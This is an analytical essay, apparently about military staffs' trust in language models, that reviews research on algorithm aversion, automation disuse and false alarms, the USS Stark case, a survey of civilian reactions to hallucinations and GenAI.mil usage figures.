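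A worker and an AI together can succeed more often than either alone, even if the worker misses many of the AI's errors. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. If she redoes every task on which she catches an AI error, their joint success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75 × *d*, where *d* is the share of the AI's errors that she catches. The joint rate exceeds her own 75% when *d* is above about 0.38. If she catches 80% of the errors, the joint rate is 86%.

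But stress and haste make people worse at checking as well as at writing, so human weakness counts against checking a draft as well as against writing by hand. If fatigue makes the officer get two citations wrong when she writes, it may also push *d* below the level at which the draft is worth having. An exercise could measure both effects by giving some tired officers drafts with planted errors and asking others to write the same annex from scratch. Without such figures, the reply is fairly convincing for citations, which even a tired officer can look up, but weak for fords and targets, where she may have nothing to check against.

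Users can distrust a tool and still keep using it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* compares AI with rifles that jammed in firefights and lost soldiers' trust. It argues that soldiers must understand the faults of new equipment, and that leaders need training in what to do when it fails. For a staff that uses a language model, that would include being able to write an annex without the model when they cannot check its output fast enough.

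## Are machines forgiven less than people?

Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human to an algorithm that does as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. For example, an officer may drop a language model after one false citation and have a lieutenant write the annexes by hand, even if he errs just as often, because she finds his mistakes easier to excuse. The annexes then take longer to write and are no more accurate.

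### Betting on a formula or a person

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments. The algorithm in these experiments was a statistical formula, far simpler than a language model.

In the first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read facts about real students, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. They then forecast each student's percentile among classmates on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

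The researchers randomly varied what people saw beforehand. One group made forecasts for 15 students and learned the true result after each one. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, and a third saw both the model's forecasts and their own. The rest went straight to the paid round of ten forecasts, which paid $1 for each one within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before that round, everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

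The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet most people who had seen the model's results chose their own forecasts, and they were much less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results. Seeing errors in their own forecasts did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on themselves.

In two further experiments, run online, participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. One forecast earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for every place it was off. In another experiment, back at the business school, participants chose between the model and an earlier participant, rather than between the model and themselves.

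| Task and human rival | People | Human's extra error in practice | Fall in share choosing the model | Fall in confidence in the model | Fall in confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, oneself | 361 | 15% | about 40 points | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Air travel, oneself | 410 | 97% | about 13 points | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Air travel, repeated | 1,036 | 90% | about 15 points | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Students, another person | 354 | 15% | about 23 points | 0.4 | 0.2 |

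The drops in how often people chose the model are estimates from the published test statistics. Each is the difference between people who had seen both the model's and the human's results and people who had not seen the model's. People rated their confidence in each forecaster on a five-point scale, and each drop in confidence is the difference between the ratings of people who had seen that forecaster's results and those of people who had not.

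In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and the rule for paying them for their forecasts varied. The aversion persisted under every payment rule. It was strongest when a forecast within 20 percentiles was close enough to earn payment, apparently because the easier target made people more confident in themselves.

Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model beat the human. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller air-travel experiment the difference could be due to chance. The difference was smaller in the air-travel experiments, where the model's lead was greatest. A clear lead may therefore reduce aversion to a tool, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

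Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their results could also mean that people start with a high estimate of the algorithm based on little evidence, and reasonably lower it a lot once they see its results. In the larger air-travel experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen only their own results expected to get 8 right themselves. Both estimates were about half as high as without practice, but the model's had started much higher.

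Belief updating explains the bets less well. After seeing the model perform, people were about equally confident in it and in the human, and they still expected the model to be exactly right more often. Yet most bet on the human, a costly choice that is a clearer sign of aversion than the fall in confidence.

The model also performed poorly in absolute terms. Its forecasts earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means that it came within 5 percentiles on fewer than one forecast in five, and participants saw it miss repeatedly. The experiments therefore do not show how an officer would react to a wrong citation from a language model that gets 19 in 20 right.

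### What people think of algorithms before they see an error

People often start out favoring algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far advice moves a person's estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. They measured how far each person moved toward the advice, so someone who first guessed 143 pounds and settled on 153 would have given it a weight of 0.5. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for people who thought it came from other participants. People also gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm when forecasting song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic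 attraction (0.38 against 0.26). On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

Logg and colleagues then reused the air-travel task without showing anyone a track record. When participants chose between the algorithm and another participant, 88% bet on the algorithm, but only 66% did so when the alternative was their own forecast. An officer who could write the annex herself may therefore drop a model more readily than a commander choosing between the model and a staff officer he has never met.

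These results do not contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because the participants here never saw the algorithm fail. They suggest that trust in an algorithm often starts high, so it can fall further after an error.

### The same mistake by a human and by a machine

A cleaner comparison shows people the same mistakes and varies only whether a human or a computer makes them. In *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017), people made 14 forecasts about hospital operations, such as how long surgery would take, with advice from either a human or a computer. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received bad advice. People did not follow the human more in general, but after the bad advice, use of the computer's advice fell significantly more than use of the human's.

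Prahl's later dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine* (2018), includes that experiment and adds two more. People judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, and the difference grew when the machine had replaced a human. Military users may therefore be less patient with a language model that takes over a respected sergeant's work than with one that does something new.

In *To err is human, not algorithmic*, Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) separately measured forgiveness, blame and the wish to act. They recruited people online to read about a recruiter, a loan officer or an algorithm wrongly rejecting a man named John for a job or a mortgage. After excluding inattentive readers, they compared 709 people's answers on five-point scales.

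| Reaction to the error | Human erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the error acceptable | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Forgives the decision maker | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Blames the decision maker | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Holds it accountable | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Wants training (human) or improvement (algorithm) | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Wants to fire the human or stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |

Readers forgave the algorithm less than the human, but they also blamed it less. This makes sense if people see blame and forgiveness as responses to someone who could have chosen differently. The difference in forgiveness was small, with whether a human or an algorithm was at fault accounting for about 2% of the variation in the answers. The difference did not grow when the outcome for John was more serious.

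The gap is much larger for the wish to stop using the algorithm or fire the recruiter, but this comparison is unfair because firing a recruiter takes away someone's livelihood, while switching off software hurts nobody in the story. For a military staff, a closer equivalent would be to stop assigning annexes to a lieutenant who wrote a bad one, which a commander might do quite readily.

Readers of a story also have nothing at stake. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies), separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. The readers in the study by Renier and colleagues were bystanders. Prahl and Van Swol put people in the decision maker's position, so their experiment is the better guide to what a staff officer would do.

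Some evidence points the other way. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) examined how consumers respond to a brand after a harmful error. According to the American Marketing Association's summary, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), people were more forgiving when an algorithm was at fault than when a human was. But this depended on conditions including whether the algorithm learns and whether the task is subjective or interactive. A language model learns from data and interacts with its user, so the leniency may not extend to it.

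The consumers were also judging the brand, and a customer can excuse a company while losing trust in its software. Similarly, after the false report about the Chinese ship, a reader might think better of the command because a chatbot caused the error, but trust chatbots less.

Correcting a mistake may even reverse the preference for people over machines. In *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic* (2020), Sun and Cryder presented scenarios in which a human and an algorithm made similar mistakes and then corrected them. People were more likely to trust the algorithm with the next task, and a second study with 761 people found the same across six fields. Perhaps people assume that a corrected program stays corrected. That assumption is weaker for a language model, which can produce the right paragraph number in one conversation and invent one again in the next.

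### The argument from expected perfection

The usual explanation for harsher reactions to machines is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines work almost without error. Applied to language models, the argument has three premises:

1. People expect machines to be nearly perfect.
2. An error that breaks an expectation costs more trust than one people saw coming.
3. People judge a language model as a machine.

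It follows that people will forgive a language model's errors less than a person's. If a premise is weak, this conclusion could still be true for other reasons, but there would be no grounds for assuming that results about older machines carry over to language models.

#### Do people expect near perfection?

The estimate of 30 exact hits out of 50 shows that they did expect a lot of the forecasting model. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that predict outcomes such as loan defaults and repeat offending. Most respondents underestimated how often the algorithms erred and would accept even fewer errors than they estimated.

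Unlike those algorithms, language models have a public reputation for making things up. Only 3% of respondents to a survey on hallucinations expressed unrestricted trust in them, according to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). DefenseScoop reports that Creed, the doctrine director, says people will review every line a language model produces, so writers who work under that rule have already been told to expect errors.

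But a user can expect errors in general and still be surprised by a particular one. An officer may know that chatbots hallucinate but still assume that a tool with access to the manuals will get a paragraph number right. Better models could also revive the old expectation. If a tool makes no visible mistakes for six months, its users may stop expecting any. The premise is therefore weak as a general claim about today's users, but it may hold for particular tasks and for people who have had a long run of good results.

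#### Does a broken expectation explain the lost trust?

If people forgive machines less because they expect more of them, raising those expectations should make people react more harshly to the same error. Renier and colleagues tested this by telling some readers that the algorithm usually outperformed humans and others that it did about as well. The two groups found the error equally acceptable and felt equally bad about its consequences. This is modest evidence against the explanation, because one sentence in a story may be too little to change what people expect.

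Other results also fit this explanation poorly. In the smaller air-travel experiment, people who had seen the model perform said on average that it had done about as well as they expected. Confidence fell least in this experiment, so it may be that few people were disappointed. In the study by Renier and colleagues, readers who learned of a single error guessed that the decision maker, human or algorithm, made such mistakes in 31% of cases, so one error led them to assume many more, whatever they had believed beforehand.

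Experiments that test only machines cannot show whether people forgive machines less than they forgive other people. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people identified pictures from memory with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. People may react to human helpers in the same way. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) found that errors by a human adviser lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again. How an AI assistant intervened did not significantly change that loss.

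Dietvorst and colleagues suggest another explanation. Their participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people forgive mistakes partly because they expect improvement, they will be less forgiving of a machine that seems unable to learn, even if they never thought it was perfect. An officer who corrects a language model on Monday and finds the same false citation on Thursday would have good reason to doubt that it will improve.

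#### Do people judge a language model as a machine?

Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the Army's doctrine writers, advises treating the tool like a "resourceful and motivated young officer who might not know all the information". Soldiers who take this view will not expect perfection, so an error will not surprise them. Commanders expect new lieutenants to make mistakes, so they check their work but keep giving them tasks.

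Judging a model as a person can make people more forgiving of ignorance and less forgiving of fabrication. A young officer might well use an outdated manual, as the tool at Fort Leavenworth did, and his commander would tell him to get the new edition. If the officer invented a paragraph, it would look like a lie. The parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment were likewise harder on a chatbot's strange mistakes than on its understandable ones.

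McMahan was also giving advice, which the Army chose to publish in a press release about its use of AI. His remark does not describe how he or his colleagues reacted when the tool failed.

Soldiers can treat machines as more than equipment. Prahl cites research in which people who worked with bomb-disposal robots put themselves in danger to protect them and held funerals for those beyond repair. Affection for a robot that has taken a blast in someone's place is very different from patience with a program that gets citations wrong, but it makes a sharp division between machines and people harder to defend. However, participants in Prahl and Van Swol's experiment felt they had much more in common with a human adviser than with an automated one. Unlike a language model, the automated adviser gave only forecasts and did not write fluent English or apologize.

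People probably judge a language model partly as a machine and partly as a person, depending on the task. When it looks up a paragraph number, a user may expect it to be as accurate as a search engine or a database. When it drafts a commander's intent, the short statement of what an operation should achieve, the closest comparison is a colleague's first draft. If so, the same officer could be stricter about a wrong paragraph number than about flaws in the draft.

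People also have good reason to react more strongly to a model's error than to a lieutenant's, because the model may repeat the error for anyone in the force who asks a similar question. When a lieutenant misremembers a paragraph, his commander learns about only that lieutenant. A headquarters can therefore reasonably warn every unit about the model and not about the lieutenant. But the risk of repetition across the force doesn't make the model less reliable than the lieutenant on the annex in front of the officer.

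### Errors on tasks that people find easy

A machine can also lose more trust than a person because it makes different mistakes. Someone who can do a hard task can usually do an easy one of the same kind, so a mistake on an easy task is a bad sign about a person's ability. Machines often fail at easy tasks even when they can do harder ones of the same kind.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust*, had people look for targets with the help of an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. On difficult trials, people whose aid had missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more than people whose aid had missed difficult ones. A second experiment produced the same reaction when the aid erred on both easy and difficult trials,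 whether it missed targets or raised false alarms.

The first experiment is a clear case of disuse. The aid that missed easy targets missed none of the difficult ones, but people distrusted it on the difficult ones, where it did best and they needed it most, and their overall performance suffered. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that missed obvious targets would also miss hidden ones, which would be a fair conclusion about a human spotter but was wrong about this aid.

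Inventing a doctrine citation is an error on an easy task, since an officer with the manual open can copy a paragraph number without effort. A model that gets it wrong looks incompetent to her. The same model may be very good at something she finds hard, such as comparing 40 reports in three languages, but the findings of Madhavan and colleagues suggest that she will doubt the comparison as well.

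Anthis and colleagues found almost no such penalty with their AI drawing tool, perhaps because participants saw a summary of its results. The two tools also differed greatly, and people may have learned to expect uneven performance after 20 years of using software that does some things very well and others very badly. Madhavan and colleagues recommended giving operators specific information about an aid's limits so that they could compare its accuracy with their own.

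Users are most likely to notice a model's errors on easy tasks. The mistakes an officer sees are therefore mostly on tasks where she needed the least help, and they may be a poor guide to the model's value on harder tasks.

### What newer studies add

Two meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that people prefer humans to AI on average, but only modestly. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and finds an average aversion to AI of *d* = −0.21, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person's response to a human would be more favorable than another random person's response to AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The paper also describes the aversion as strongly dependent on context and changing rapidly.

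*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) reports that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for an answer tailored to the individual. Otherwise they prefer humans, with a *d* of −0.50, which corresponds to about 64% in the same comparison. Finding a doctrine paragraph requires no such tailoring, so on this account an officer's preference would depend on whether she thinks the model is better at it than a person. A visible error gives her a direct reason to doubt that it is.

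Neither average measures what happens after an error. Both pool studies of many kinds of AI and many kinds of reaction, so a staff cannot use them to estimate how much further trust in a model would fall than trust in a lieutenant. Nobody appears to have published a direct test with soldiers and a language model. In a simple test, researchers could give staff officers the same annex with the same invented paragraph, tell half of them that a lieutenant wrote it and half that a model did, and record which author they choose for the next one. Researchers could also vary how often each author had been right before, to see whether any difference remains when the author has a good record.

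The participants in the main experiments were mostly students and people recruited online. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked some of their 364 online participants to imagine being military operators checking images for security risks. They found that both the severity and the timing of an AI's error affected trust, but they did not recruit a military sample or compare the AI with a human classifier.

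The closest group to a military staff is the 70 US national security professionals in one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, most of them government employees or contractors. They forecast events such as Britain's departure from the European Union, with advice from either an algorithm or other forecasters. Unlike the 301 members of the public who did the same tasks, they gave little weight to advice from either source, which made their forecasts less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. They never saw the algorithm make a mistake, so their caution was not a reaction to an error. If staff officers are similar, many will have little trust in a model to lose, and the more common problem may be that they rely on it too little from the start.

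## Giving up a useful tool after it errs

A captain who finds a false citation in a draft order may check every citation from then on. She may stop asking the model for citations but still let it shorten her paragraphs. Or she may stop using the model altogether. This last response is blanket dismissal, which means giving up a tool for all tasks because of errors on some. A major may also have stopped using the same model without seeing it make a mistake, because his headquarters told him to stop for security reasons.

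### Four responses that look alike

After a model errs, a user usually loses the least by checking its answers more, as long as each lookup is quick. It makes sense for her to stop using it for one kind of request if its work there, once checked, is no better or faster than her own. She loses the most by giving it up entirely, because she also gives up its help with tasks it had done well.

| Response | Log-ins | Requests to the model | Facts she looks up |
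|---|---|---|---|
| Checks more | Same | Same | More |
| Uses it for fewer tasks | About the same | One kind disappears | Same or fewer |
| Drops it for all tasks | Stop | Stop | None from the model |
| Obeys an order to stop | Stop, or move to another tool | Stop, or move | None from that model |

A headquarters that counts only log-ins would miss officers who check the tool's output more often or use it for fewer tasks. It also could not tell an officer who had lost faith in the tool from one who was following orders.

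The US Navy has issued several such orders. In an early memo, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the Navy described commercial language models as "not recommended for operational use cases" until it had approved security controls for them, according to Federal News Network. It discouraged their use because of possible leaks. Jane Rathbun, who then ran the Navy's information technology, warned that people might accidentally release sensitive or classified material by typing it into an unregulated model. For AI-generated code, the Navy required thorough review and testing in a controlled setting before anyone used it.

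The Navy later sent an email telling sailors to stop using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for work or personal use. Wccftech's *China's DeepSeek AI Faces First Ban* attributes the order to security and ethical concerns about the model's origins.

By 2026 the Navy was encouraging staff to use language models, but only on one platform. According to ExecutiveGov, a new memo told commands to report their generative AI tools so that the Navy could consolidate them. CDO Magazine gives April 30 as the deadline for moving to GenAI.mil. Staff may not enter protected health information or personally identifiable information there, so a Navy nurse or personnel clerk may use the platform very little even if she trusts it. A sailor who gave up another tool to meet the deadline may still have thought it excellent. Low use or a change of tools under these rules is therefore not evidence that hallucinations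 drove anyone away.

### The hidden soldiers of Fort Sill

The closest military experiments used a much simpler aid than a language model. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, describes several in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides of Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. The students had help from a "contrast detector", which the researchers told them was a program that scanned each slide for contrasts suggesting a human. It showed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

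#### When the aid answered first

In one experiment, the students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. They knew that the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. The probability that a student erred was .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues count the first kind of error as misuse and the second as disuse, and conclude that misuse was more likely regardless of the aid's accuracy.

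That conclusion is about each opportunity to err, and a good aid gives its user far more opportunities for disuse than for misuse. Suppose the two figures are simple shares of slides, which is a rough reading of the researchers' statistics. Over 200 slides, a student with an aid that is right 90% of the time would accept about five of its 20 wrong answers (misuse) and reject about 23 of its 180 correct ones (disuse). With an aid that is right 60% of the time, she would make about 22 errors from misuse and 16 from disuse. The two totals are equal at an accuracy of about 68%, and above that disuse causes more errors. A language model that is right 19 times in 20 gives its user 19 chances to reject a correct answer for every chance to accept a wrong one.

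The figure of .27 also overstates misuse because some students would have made the same mistake without any aid, especially where the camouflage was good enough to fool both them and the program.

#### When the aid answered second

In other experiments, the students gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. After 200 slides, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The researchers then offered cafeteria coupons worth 50 cents for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and each student chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. Among students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own. The same report describes a similar experiment by Moes and others, in which 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

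Distrust only partly explains why people give up a useful tool after it errs. In one of the experiments, 23% of students wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others thought a reward should depend on their own work. About 17% of those with an automated aid gave this kind of reason, as did 44% of those with a human helper. A staff officer may likewise feel that they should write the orders they sign, and refuse a model's draft even if they don't consider the model unreliable.

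Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the switch from misuse to disuse mainly to timing. When an answer is already on the screen, people are tempted to adopt it and skip their own search, whereas people who have already committed to an answer have less use for a second opinion. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in what they measured. The first measured what students did on each slide, and the second measured a single choice about whom to bet on next.

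Both measures have counterparts in staff work. A language model normally produces its draft before the officer has written anything, which makes it easy for her to accept a false citation in it. Her decision whether to use the model again the next week is more like the bet. The same officer could therefore rely on the model too much until somebody catches the error, and then too little for weeks afterward.

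#### What an explanation did

Dzindolet and others followed this work with three studies of Cameron University students, published as *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. This fits the 2001 report, in which students expected machines to be nearly perfect. Although those students knew their helper was imperfect, they expected a machine to make about 14 errors in 200 slides and a person to make about 46.

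After the students saw the aid make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were not warranted.

These results are the best support in this line of research for the worry that people abandon good tools after seeing mistakes. They also give reason for caution about the obvious remedy, explaining the errors. An explanation makes a strange error seem ordinary, but it does not make the aid more accurate. A student who learns that a tree's shadow can produce the same contrast as a man can doubt the aid on slides with deep shadow. But if the explanation merely reassures her, she will follow a poor aid as readily as a good one. In judging the aid's accuracy, an explained error counts as much as an unexplained one, unless the explanation shows which future answers the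 same problem affects.

An instructor could make this mistake with a language model. Suppose he tells a staff that the model invents paragraph numbers because it has seldom seen the real ones. The staff may find the errors less alarming and go back to using the model. But their orders will contain just as many false citations as before, unless the explanation also leads them to check the citations against the manual.

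#### From cafeteria coupons to combat

These students risked losing only a few coupons. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to put in more effort and rely less on machines when the stakes were higher, so disuse might be a bigger problem than misuse in combat. They suggest that such highly motivated people might not misuse automation at all, and cite interviews in which some Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems.

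That is weak evidence, because the report gives no count of those soldiers and does not describe what the systems did. Other parts of the report also weaken its reasoning. In the same framework, fatigue and many simultaneous tasks push people toward automation, and combat brings plenty of both. Dzindolet and colleagues also predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about combat. The Patriot crew that shot down an allied jet two years later acted on a machine's wrong identification, so misuse also occurs in combat.

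An older experiment with a different kind of machine also gives reason to doubt that people will abandon tools quickly. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange-juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems, each of which people could run by hand or leave to automatic control, and one of them failed periodically. Participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after failures, although Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, had predicted that trust would drop sharply after a failure and recover slowly. They mostly kept whichever type of control they had started with.

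Habit may therefore lead people to stick with a tool they already use and to avoid one they have never adopted. If this holds for staffs, a false citation in the first week would do more lasting harm than the same citation in the sixth month. The pasteurization study did not test this directly, though the arithmetic of belief updating supports the same conclusion.

### False alarms and misses

The contrast detector could report a soldier on an empty slide (a false alarm) or fail to report one who was there (a miss). A designer can usually make one error rarer and the other more common by changing how much evidence the detector needs before it reports a soldier.

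After many false alarms, people stop acting on the alarm, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which publicizing an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this effect. After misses, people stop treating the alarm's silence as a sign of safety and start checking for danger themselves. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms hurt performance more overall, because they affected both how people responded to the alarm and how much they relied on its silence, while misses seemed to affect only reliance on the silence.

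Even an excellent alarm produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a ship's sensor picks up 100,000 signals, of which 100 come from missiles. The alarm sounds for 99 of the missiles and 1% of the other signals, so the crew hears 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. About 91% of the alarms are false. Sailors may reasonably find this maddening, but each alarm raises the chance of a missile from one in a thousand to about one in eleven, which is high enough to justify checking the screen. Judged by whether the alarm improves decisions, silencing it would be disuse.

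#### The silenced alarm on the USS *Stark*

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the ship's crew. The *Stark* carried the SLQ-32, a console that detects the radar signals of approaching aircraft and missiles. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the main operator had switched off the sound that warned of incoming missiles. He later said it went off too easily and distracted him from analyzing other signals.

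He kept working at the console's screen, and a technician there heard the fighter's radar lock on to the ship shortly before the first missile hit. This was narrower use, in the terms used above, because the operator dropped one function he found unreliable and kept the others. That can be a sensible reaction to a language model that errs on one task. It was much riskier here because the function he dropped was for an event that might happen once in a career and leave no time to reconsider.

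Silencing the alarm may not have changed the outcome. Neither of the console's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen, and according to the Naval Institute's account, the software's data on the Exocet may have been flawed or out of date. If so, the alarm might not have sounded even with the sound on. The crew also had other warnings. About seven minutes before the first hit, the officer in charge of the ship's tactical response knew that the fighter's radar had locked on. A lookout also reported an incoming missile, but the report never reached that officer.

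The Navy's investigators emphasized factors other than the silenced warning in their report, which was released with redactions (Department of the Navy, 2018). They found that the officer gave little or no credence to the idea that the Iraqi pilot would attack, and that two weapons positions were empty as the attack began. The case is good evidence that false alarms can lead a trained operator to silence a warning close to a war zone, but it does little to show that silencing the warning led to deaths.

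#### Inventions and omissions

An invented fact resembles a false alarm because the model reports something that is not there, while an omission, such as the mined bridge missing from a summary, resembles a miss.

If the findings about alarms carry over, invented facts will lead more users to abandon a model than equally important omissions will. Omissions are also harder to notice, which would widen the difference. A staff might drop a model that invents one harmless citation a day and keep one that leaves out a vital report once a month. This extrapolates from warning lights to prose, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

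Developers can make the same trade-off with language models that designers make with alarms. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will invent less but leave more questions unanswered. These gaps are easier to notice than an alarm's misses, because an officer can see "I don't know" and fill the gap, while an alarm that misses a threat is as silent as it is when there is no threat.

The comparison is closest for software that flags suspicious claims in a draft. If it flags 50 correct citations for every false one, officers will probably learn to click past the flags, as the *Stark*'s operator turned off the audible alarm. A staff that wants people to heed the flags should consider how many are false alarms as well as how many fabrications the software catches.

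### What civilian users say they did

Evidence about language models themselves comes mainly from civilians. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

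Most of the behavior changes people described were moderate. One person went back to ordinary web searches. Another had become a bit suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. About 38% said they always verified the model's output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. A quarter of participants said they decided what to check based on how much an error would matter. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation and do not produce blanket mistrust.

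The survey is encouraging on that point, but people who had never caught an error may make up much of the 49% whose trust was unchanged, and they had little reason to trust the model less. Only 68% of the users reported having encountered a hallucination, while 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure.

About 127 of the 187 users had knowingly encountered a hallucination, and about 95 reported some loss of trust, but the percentages alone don't show how much these groups overlap. If all 95 were among the 127, then three quarters of the users who had seen a hallucination lost trust. If as many of the 95 as possible came from the other 60 users, the share falls to 28%. The survey is therefore compatible with loss of trust being either the usual reaction to a hallucination or a fairly unusual one.

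The second possibility is more plausible than it sounds, because some people lost trust while filling in the questionnaire. It included an example of a hallucination, and a few participants had apparently not heard of the problem before. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Another had used ChatGPT to summarize a lot of texts and wondered about giving it up altogether. Soldiers who read about the Chinese ship in the news were in a similar position, since they also learned of an error without having caught one. But these comments do not show how either participant behaved a month later.

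#### The limits of asking people

Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. People who had already abandoned language models were less likely to answer, because they had little reason to volunteer for a survey about them. A survey of current users will therefore understate how many people have stopped using the tools.

Participants also had to remember how much they had trusted the model before an error and compare that with how they felt afterwards, and nobody had recorded the earlier level. Someone who started out skeptical could truthfully answer that nothing had changed, and several participants said they had been wary from the beginning.

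Participants' reports of checking the model's output deserve particular caution, because some who said they always verified it also admitted relying on its summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Their own participants reported being much more careful. The two studies asked different people different questions, which can change the results considerably, so the gap does not prove that anyone was exaggerating.

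Even an accurate account of trust would not show what people do, and Ryser and colleagues themselves recommend comparing their results with chat logs.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by making people choose, as Dreyfuss and Raux did with their parenting chatbot and Anthis and colleagues did with their drawing tool. But neither team tracked individual people's everyday use of a tool before and after an error, and neither recruited soldiers.

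Researchers could fill that gap fairly cheaply with an experiment on a military staff. They could let officers write annexes with a model for a month, then insert one false citation into the drafts of half of them, chosen at random, and point it out before anyone acted on the order. The logs would show whether those officers opened the manual more often, stopped asking for citations or stopped using the model. Comparing them with the other half would separate the effects of the error from those of other changes, such as a new deadline or a new rule from headquarters.

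### What GenAI.mil's totals can show

The Pentagon publishes one kind of behavioral evidence, the number of people who use GenAI.mil. The platform passed one million unique users two months after its launch, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name). The department counted over 1.6 million users within six months, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July.

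On September 22, four days after CNN's story about the Chinese ship, a senior official again put the total number of users at 1.7 million. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures cannot both be current and define a user the same way, because the users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. The official may have repeated the figure from July, or the two counts may have used different definitions.

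Figures for daily use are just as uncertain. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day", DefenseScoop (2026) reports. In September James Mazol, another senior official, estimated that about half a million used it "pretty much every day", according to Harper. It is far more likely that Michael was describing everyone who had tried the platform than that two thirds of daily users left over the summer, so the gap between the two figures is weak evidence that hallucinations drove users away.

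No newer total appears to have come out between late September and early December, so the available figures end within a week of CNN's story. That is too soon to show whether the story had any effect.

A longer series of totals would still be a poor measure of distrust, because a count of everyone who has ever logged in cannot fall. Suppose 300,000 people catch an invented fact in October and never return, while 400,000 others try the platform for the first time. The count would rise by 400,000, the same as if nobody had left. A weekly count could fall, but it would also change with holidays, exercises and new features.

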